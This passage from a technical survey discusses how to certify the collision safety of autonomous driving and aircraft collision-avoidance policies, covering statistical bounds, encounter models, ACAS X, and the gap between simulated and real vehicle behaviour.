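| 10 minutes | 3.1 ± 0.4 | 3.0 ± 0.4 |
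| 30 minutes | 2.8 ± 0.4 | 2.6 ± 0.4 |
| 3 hours | 3.6 ± 0.4 | 2.8 ± 0.4 |
| 30 hours | 2.2 ± 0.3 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

*Percentage of runs in which the tested car caused a collision, from Cornelisse and colleagues, for policies trained on 50,000 scenes.*

The differences between the two kinds of partner do not clearly exceed the stated uncertainty. The largest is 1.1 percentage points, for the policy without human data. The ± values match one standard error for 2,000 independent runs, which makes this difference about 1.7 standard errors, and the usual threshold is about two. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 2,000 runs come from only 200 scenes. If all ten runs of a scene always ended the same way, the standard errors would be about three times as large. (Both kinds of partner appeared in the same scenes, so comparing results scene by scene might reveal a difference that the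 averages do not.)

The effect of human data is clearer. In 10,000 other scenes with recorded partners, the policy trained without human data caused 213 collisions, and one trained with it caused 62. Its collisions were also less severe. The car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour in 2.0% of its measured collisions, compared with 23.3% for the policy trained without human data.

Part of this improvement may come from testing against recorded traffic. That traffic reacted to the human who originally drove the tested car, so it is realistic only while the policy stays near that human's position. The policy without human data drove much faster and was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind where the human had been, compared with 5.6 metres for the policy with human data. A policy that drives like the recorded human therefore gets more realistic traffic as well as a better score.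 Rule-based partners can adjust to either policy. When tested with them, thirty minutes of human data reduced the collision rate by only 1.0 percentage point (about 1.8 standard errors), and thirty hours reduced it by 1.6 points (about 3.2 standard errors).

Policies trained only with recorded partners can also do worse with other partners. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some that caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded partners, but had collision rates of 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of themselves. Each policy did best with the partners it had trained with.

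### When a new policy changes the traffic

People also adapt to the policy. Suppose a developer finds that its delivery robots come too close to people, so it makes the robots brake earlier. People notice and begin to walk in front of the robots, so recordings from before the update no longer show how people behave. The developer can record new data and adjust the policy again, but that may change people's behaviour once more.

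The style experiments by Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that such effects can be large. The network that imitates human drivers caused a collision in 17.9% of the busy scenes when all its partners were aggressive, and in 35.7% when they were cautious. If real drivers responded the same way, switching a fleet from an aggressive to a cautious style could double the collisions caused by the drivers around it.

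If the partners are simulated and react realistically, the tester can run a new test after every update. With human partners, the new data come from the road, so the developer needs some guarantee before deploying the new policy there. *Iterative conformal methods* provide one by limiting how much the policy changes at each step.

Take one car that plans its path in advance and one other road user, whose path the car predicts:

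1. Drive N times with the current plan. Each time, record the largest distance between the other's predicted and actual positions.
2. Use conformal prediction to turn these distances into an error margin q. For 999 runs and ε = 1%, q is the 990th smallest distance. Averaged over the samples that could have been drawn, the other road user stays within q of the prediction in at least 99% of new runs with the same plan.
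3. Choose a new plan that differs from the old one by at most a distance d at any moment. Assume that the other's path then shifts by at most L × d, where L measures how strongly it reacts.
4. Require the new plan to keep a distance of more than 0.25 + q + L × d from the predicted path.
5. Drive with the new plan, collect new data and repeat.

The margin in step 4 follows from the triangle inequality. Let ŷ be the prediction, y the other's actual path under the old plan and y′ its path under the new one. Then

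|y′ − ŷ| ≤ |y − ŷ| + |y′ − y| ≤ q + L × d

where the last step holds in at least 99% of runs. The new plan therefore leads to a collision at most 1% of the time, even though nobody has tried it yet. With q = 0.2 metres, L = 0.5 and d = 0.3 metres, the car must stay 0.60 metres from the predicted path instead of 0.45. If no plan leaves that much room, the car has to make a smaller change or keep its old plan.

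The updates can settle down or escalate. Suppose the plan shifts by at most M times any increase in the margin. Ignoring sampling noise and the extra allowance in step 4, each shift then causes another that is at most M × L times as large. If M × L is below 1, the shifts shrink towards zero. If it is above 1, they may keep growing, as when a car leaves more room, others move into it, and the car moves away again.

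The guarantee depends on L, and the developer cannot determine L from runs with a single plan. The developer has to vary the plan and observe the reactions, or assume a value. If L is 1 instead of 0.5, the other road user in the example may move 0.3 metres, but the margin allows for only 0.15. At an intersection there may be no usable L, because a driver who sees the car arrive slightly later may decide to go first instead of waiting, and a tiny change in the car's plan then completely changes the driver's path. The guarantee is therefore least reliable where road users negotiate over who goes first.

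With more vehicles, the others also react to one another. Suppose one car changes its plan by d, and each of the m others shifts by at most L times the combined shifts of all the rest. If x is the largest shift among them, then x ≤ L(d + (m − 1)x), which gives

x ≤ L × d / (1 − L(m − 1)), provided that L(m − 1) < 1

For L = 0.2, the bound is 0.2d with one other car, 0.25d with two, and d with five. With six, there is no bound. A group of ten cars would have a bound only if L were below 0.125.

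In a distributed version, each car calculates its own margin from its own data. The bound is looser because each car must also allow for neighbours changing their plans in the same round. The error probabilities also add up, so to keep the chance that any margin fails at 1%, each of ten cars can have a failure probability of only 0.1%. Each car then needs at least 999 runs per round, compared with 99 for a single car.

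### Treating every other driver as an opponent

A developer can require the policy to be safe whatever the other agents do. The pursuit version of the three-car problem does this by requiring two cars to escape the best possible pursuer. If a policy passes such a test, it is safe with any mix of drivers, however they react to an update, as long as their vehicles have the assumed speed and turn rate.

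Assuming the worst case means that far fewer situations count as safe. In the head-on example, a hostile driver can turn right whenever the other car turns left. The distance then keeps shrinking until both have turned 90 degrees, and no steering can prevent a collision if the cars start less than 1.34 metres apart. Two cooperating cars need only 0.78 metres. A policy designed for the worst case also has to avoid distances between these two values, although most drivers would help to prevent the collision. On a two-lane road, an oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line at any moment, so a car that had to be safe against this could hardly use the road.

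Caution can also keep a car from completing its route. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy trained by self-play with one of the same design that imitates human drivers. In the hardest part of the benchmark, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, the self-play policy completed 35% of its route on average and the imitating policy 47%. The self-play policy gave way to the hostile vehicles and often got stuck, while the imitating policy tended to drive fast enough to leave them behind. Over the whole benchmark, however, the imitating policy's collisions were faster, averaging 5.27 metres per second compared with 1.95 for the self-play policy. Rowe and colleagues did not train either policy against adversaries, so a policy designed for the worst case might be even more cautious.

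Testers can instead limit the adversary, as adaptive stress testing does by penalising unlikely behaviour. They can also test the policy separately with each kind of partner on a fixed list and require it to pass every time. If the list has eight kinds, the union bound lets the tester split the allowed error probability equally among the eight tests. Showing with 99% confidence that the collision probability is at most 0.1% with every kind then takes 6,682 collision-free runs per kind, or about 53,000 in all. The 0.1% limit holds however often each kind turns up, because a weighted average of the eight probabilities cannot exceed the largest of them. It covers encounters with two kinds of partner at once, such as a cautious car ahead and an aggressive one behind, only if each such combination is also on the list.

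## Do the simulated situations match real traffic and real vehicles?

Even if the other drivers in a test behave realistically, a certificate covers only encounters drawn from the tester's starting distribution, with vehicles that move as they do in the simulator. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) derive bounds from random rollouts by assuming that the simulator reproduces the real robot's randomness exactly, which they say never fully holds in practice. The real collision probability can therefore exceed ε even when the certificate is correct.

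### Uniform draws, recordings and fitted models

Most tests of the three steering cars draw the starting states uniformly. Uniform sampling needs no traffic data and covers the whole state space, but real traffic is not uniform, because cars keep to lanes, leave from the same places and slow down near each other.

Recorded traffic contains situations in realistic proportions, but rare ones may be missing. A type of encounter that makes up one in 10,000 real encounters has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 recordings. If a policy avoids a collision in each of 1,000 independently recorded encounters, the upper bound on its collision probability in real encounters is 0.46% at 99% confidence. Rerunning the same recordings does not lower this bound because it adds no independent encounters.

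A fitted *encounter model* is a probability distribution whose parameters come from recordings. It can generate any number of new encounters, including combinations that nobody recorded. But more runs only tighten the bound for the traffic the model generates, and they don't correct any error in the fit.

### Encounter models from radar data

Aviation has used such models since the 1980s to test systems that warn pilots of an imminent collision. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, review how developers build them. Before work on ACAS X began, researchers updated the models with nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. The method has five steps:

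1. Search the tracks for aircraft that came close to each other.
2. Extract variables such as altitude, speed, climb rate and turn rate.
3. Fit a *Bayesian network* to the starting values. This is a joint distribution that records which variables depend on which. Aircraft at high altitude, for example, also tend to fly fast.
4. Fit a second network to the way the values change from one time step to the next.
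5. To generate an encounter, draw starting values from the first network and extend the trajectories step by step with the second.

When an air traffic controller tells one aircraft to climb and another to stay level, their trajectories depend on each other. *Correlated* encounter models therefore sample both trajectories together. Aircraft flying by visual rules have no controller coordinating them, so *uncorrelated* models sample each trajectory separately and then combine two into an encounter. An uncorrelated model of controlled traffic would include many encounters that a controller would have prevented.

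A model that suits one kind of aircraft may not suit another. Underhill and Weinert (2021), in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, generated a million three-minute trajectories from each of several models. Helicopters had a 93% overlap with the aircraft in an older radar-based model when compared on turn rate and climb rate together, but only a 50% overlap on altitude and type of airspace, because helicopters fly lower. The radar-based model contains nothing below 500 feet, so a drone tested with it would never meet a helicopter at 300 feet.

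These models also don't include encounter rates. A simulation gives the risk per encounter, so converting it to a risk per flight hour requires separate traffic data.

### Near collisions and the risk ratio

Collisions between aircraft are so rare that developers instead count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator can then treat each aircraft as a point. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision.

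The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio, which Billingsley and colleagues used for TCAS. The calculation for a set of simulated encounters is:

risk ratio = Σ wᵢ P(NMAC in encounter i, with the system) / Σ wᵢ P(NMAC in encounter i, without it)

The weight wᵢ comes from the encounter model. Each encounter contributes a probability instead of a yes or no because the calculation allows for altimeter error.

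The International Civil Aviation Organization sets target risk ratios of 0.18 when only one aircraft has a collision avoidance system and 0.04 when both do. Simulations of the older system, TCAS, give estimated risk ratios of about 0.125 with one equipped aircraft and 0.016 with two, which are reductions in risk by factors of about 8 and 62.

Dividing the two probabilities cancels some errors in the encounter model. If the model makes every kind of dangerous encounter twice as common as it really is, both probabilities double and the ratio stays the same. But the ratio changes if the model gets the mix of encounters wrong. Suppose every encounter has a 10% risk of an NMAC without the system, and the system reduces this to 0.1% in ordinary encounters but only to 5% in difficult ones. If 1% of the model's encounters are difficult, the risk ratio is 0.015. If the real share is 10%, the true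 ratio is 0.059, which misses the target for two equipped aircraft.

The choice of encounters can also change how two systems compare. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) tested a system that only tells aircraft to speed up or slow down. In encounters from the radar-based model, its risk ratio was 6 to 69 times as high as those of systems that advise turns or changes of altitude. In another set of encounters, where one aircraft hovers, its risk ratio was 0.209, not much worse than the 0.172 of the system that advises turns.

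A risk ratio from one simulation may therefore be wrong for another. In *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023) simulated air taxis with a learned policy that keeps them apart. To account for ACAS X as a last line of defence without simulating it, they multiplied the number of NMACs by a risk ratio of 0.005 from an earlier study. They also multiplied by the chance that an NMAC is a collision, which they measured as 0.5% in traffic without any avoidance, so about 40,000 NMACs count as one expected collision. But the NMACs that remain after a learned policy has acted may be the hardest to resolve, and ACAS X could do worse in those than in ordinary encounters.

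### How ACAS X gained acceptance

TCAS follows written rules, while ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table of numbers. Its developers computed the table backwards from the moment of collision, much as a grid solver computes the value function for the steering cars. They included random pilot delays and intruder movements, and penalties for unnecessary alerts. They then alternated between simulation and adjustment for 15 months, and used stress testing to look for likely failures.

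The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, next flight-tested it in 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their simulation tools. Pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which revealed that the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft needed changes.

The 279 encounters were too few to measure the risk, and they were not random, because the planners made sure the aircraft stayed safely apart. Even a random sample of that size without an NMAC would only show, with 99% confidence, that the risk per encounter is at most 1.6%. Accidents are also too rare to measure the risk in practice. Airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years at current traffic levels. The evidence for a low collision risk therefore comes mainly from simulation, and flight tests check whether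 the simulation is realistic.

Before a system enters service, standards bodies in the United States and Europe agree on its logic and required performance, often after independent groups have evaluated it. Regulators then approve the equipment, its installation and the pilots' procedures. Once in service, the system broadcasts every instruction it gives to a pilot, so researchers and regulators can look for problems in real traffic.

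According to the review, ACAS X handles several intruders by scoring each manoeuvre against each intruder separately, then choosing the manoeuvre with the best worst-case score. When intruders are equally close on both sides, turning left and turning right can score equally badly, and the system may advise no manoeuvre. The encounter models generate mostly pairs of aircraft, so they rarely produce such cases.

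ACAS X is only a partial precedent for learned policies, because regulators accepted a table, not a neural network. Developers have tried compressing the table into networks, including the early ACAS Xu networks in which Bak and Tran found collisions. Katz and colleagues say policies from deep reinforcement learning are often brittle, and expect that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes.

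### Two rules for transferring a bound

How much higher the real collision probability can be depends on the difference between simulated and real trajectories. One measure of this difference is the *total variation distance*, τ. It is the largest gap between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. A collision is one such event, so

P_real(collision) ≤ P_sim(collision) + τ ≤ ε + τ

Another measure is the ratio of the probability densities. Suppose that no trajectory is more than W times as likely in reality as in the simulator, so that f_real(x) ≤ W f_sim(x) for every x. Integrating over all trajectories that contain a collision gives

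P_real(collision) = ∫ f_real(x) dx ≤ W ∫ f_sim(x) dx ≤ Wε

Both rules hold whenever the original certificate is true, so the confidence remains 1 − β.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and τ = 1%, the first rule gives a bound of 1.01%, about a hundred times the certified figure. More simulation would hardly lower this bound, since reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ would take about a hundred times as many runs and bring it down only to 1.0001%. If nobody has measured τ, we can infer little about real collisions from a small ε.

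Small errors in the simulator's motion model also add up over a run. If each simulated step differs from the real one by at most τ_step, whatever the current state, a run of T steps differs by at most T × τ_step, plus any difference in the starting distributions. To keep τ below 1% in a 20-second run with ten steps a second, τ_step has to be below 0.005%.

The ratio rule preserves small bounds better. With W = 3, a bound of ε = 10⁻⁴ becomes 0.03%. But W has to hold for every trajectory, so it is infinite if something happens in reality that the simulator never produces. It can also be very large when the simulated starting states are sampled uniformly. If three cars have nine coordinates in total, and real starts are also uniform but use only half of the sampled range in each coordinate, then W is 2⁹ = 512 and a certified bound of 10⁻⁵ becomes about 0.5%. For ten cars with 30 coordinates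 in total, W is about a billion.

A tester can combine the rules by setting aside the situations where the ratio is too high. If these make up a share η of real encounters, the bound is Wε + η.

### A bound that allows for simulator error

Total variation can be too strict for trajectories. If the real cars always turn 1% more slowly than the simulated ones, hardly any real trajectory exactly matches a simulated one. Then τ is close to 1 and the first rule is useless, even if every run ends the same way in reality as in simulation.

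Vincent and colleagues compare only the simulated and real outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a collision, they assume the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α. They then add α to the failure probability in the Clopper–Pearson calculation, so the bound becomes ε + α.

They also calculate how often an unadjusted bound fails. Suppose the collision probability is 0.005% in the simulator and 0.05% in reality. If a tester runs 27,000 simulations and computes the exact bound at 99% confidence, the bound will fall below the real value 99.7% of the time. A simulator error of only 0.045 percentage points thus cuts the chance that the bound holds from at least 99% to 0.3%.

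Vincent and colleagues tested the adjusted bounds on a simulated four-legged robot whose starting positions varied more or less than the tester had assumed. They tried values of α from 0 to 15 percentage points. Whenever the actual increase in failures was within α, the bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. Both the "real" and the simulated robot ran in the same physics software, so the test confirms the mathematics but does not show how large α is for a real machine.

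The paper suggests choosing α from experience or by comparing real and simulated runs. For the distribution of a continuous score, an inequality from elsewhere in the paper leaves an uncertainty of 17 percentage points after 50 real runs, at 95% confidence. Reducing this to one point would take about 15,000 real runs.

A later paper, *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026), measures the difference with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Under this measure, slightly slower turning counts as a small difference. But a small average shift can include a few large ones. If the smallest clearance between the cars shifts by one centimetre on average, it could shift by ten centimetres in up to a tenth of the runs, so the guarantee is weak when collisions are rare.

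*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead bounds the simulator's error for each state and control input, with a stated confidence over the whole state space. A tester could convert these bounds into a safety margin. For example, if each real car always stays within 5 centimetres of its simulated position, the tester could count every simulated clearance of 10 centimetres or less as a collision. But small errors at each step can grow quickly over a long run.

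*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) deals with traffic that changes while the car is driving. The car observes a quantity such as traffic density, and a generative model produces synthetic trajectories to match. The car uses these trajectories to set its safety margins, adding an allowance for errors in the model. In simulation, this led to fewer safety violations than margins from a single fixed dataset, but the guarantee still requires a limit on how wrong the generative model can be.

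### Delay, weak steering and sensor noise

Errors in the vehicle model that are harmless individually can together cause a collision. In the earlier head-on example, two steering cars turn left when one metre apart. In the simulator, they respond at once and turn at 1.1 radians per second.

| Real cars | Closest distance (collision at 0.25 m or less) |
|---|---|
| Same as simulated | 0.39 m |
| Respond 0.1 seconds late | 0.31 m |
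| Turn at only 0.8 radians per second | 0.30 m |
| Both | 0.24 m (collision) |

A tester who varies only the delay or only the turn rate will find no collision. Drawing both at random for every run also tests combinations of the two, and the usual bounds then apply to the average risk over these draws. But a fleet keeps the same steering system from one encounter to the next. If 1% of the combinations always lead to a collision when two cars meet head-on, the average risk in such meetings is 1%, but a fleet with one of those combinations will crash in all of them.

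Braking errors can be larger. A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 25 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and in 67 metres if it brakes at 3. A half-second response delay adds another 10 metres.

How long sensor errors last affects how well averaging can reduce them. Averaging ten position measurements with independent errors of 10 centimetres leaves an error of about 3 centimetres, but if the same error persists through all ten, averaging removes none of it. When aircraft systems measure the direction to an intruder, the errors persist over time, according to the review by Katz and colleagues. A simulator that draws new noise at every step would therefore make a collision avoidance system look safer than it is.

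*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that policies trained in simulation can perform well there by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. If the tester certifies the policy in the same simulator, successes that depend on these exploits count toward the certificate. Testing in a second simulator with different errors may reveal some of the exploits.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) took certified policies from simulation to a cart that balances a pole and to a quadrotor. They first certified a policy for a small region of starting states, then enlarged the region in stages with further training. Every certificate used ε = β = 1%. Both quadrotor policies from the first stage had valid certificates, but neither could complete a test flight in a more detailed simulator. The flight passed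 through several waypoints, so it may also have taken the quadrotor outside the policies' small certified regions.

The final policies flew the real quadrotor, even in the wind from a large fan. The policy trained with sensor and control noise flew more smoothly and tracked its route more accurately than the one trained without it. A controller with a mathematical safety guarantee, based on a simplified linear model, failed in the same wind. The tests covered a few flights of a single vehicle, too few to bound a failure rate.

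### What a few real runs can check

Testers can apply the same statistics to real runs, without a simulator. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, did this with a robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs. When another red object was in view, it succeeded in only 4 of 50. At 95% confidence, the success rate was at least 64.1% in the first setting and at least 3.5% in the second. Each bound applies only to its own setting. Even 50 successes in 50 runs would have shown only that the failure rate was at most 5.8%, at the same confidence.

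Testers can also use real runs to correct simulated results by pairing each real run with a simulated one from the same starting state. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) averages the results of many simulations and adds the average difference between the real and simulated results in these pairs. With 60 pairs, this reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25% for robot arms that pick up and place objects. It gave no reduction in a setting where real and simulated results were uncorrelated.

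The possible saving depends on the correlation, ρ. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove that n pairs and k additional simulations can reduce the variance of the estimate to a fraction

1 − ρ²k/(k + n)

of its value with n real runs alone. With ρ = 0.9 and many simulations, this is 0.19, so about a fifth of the real runs would be enough. They use the method for averages, such as the mean closest distance to other vehicles, and not for rare events. If one real run in 10,000 ends in a collision, 60 pairs will almost certainly contain none, and the tester has no data from which to estimate ρ.

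Pairs don't make it much easier to certify a low collision rate either. For runs from the same starting states,

P_real(collision) ≤ P_sim(collision) + P(collision in reality but not in simulation)

A tester needs 46,050 pairs with no such collision to show with 99% confidence that the last term is at most 10⁻⁴. The same number of collision-free real runs would certify the real vehicles without simulation.

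A few real runs are more useful for checking individual parts of the simulator. If a car's response delay varies by about 0.02 seconds from one trial to the next, 50 measurements give the average to within about 0.003 seconds. Testers can also compare the clearance in runs without a collision with the simulator's. If the real cars repeatedly pass 5 centimetres closer than the simulated ones from the same starting states, the simulator is too optimistic, and the tester can look for the cause in the delay, steering or sensors.
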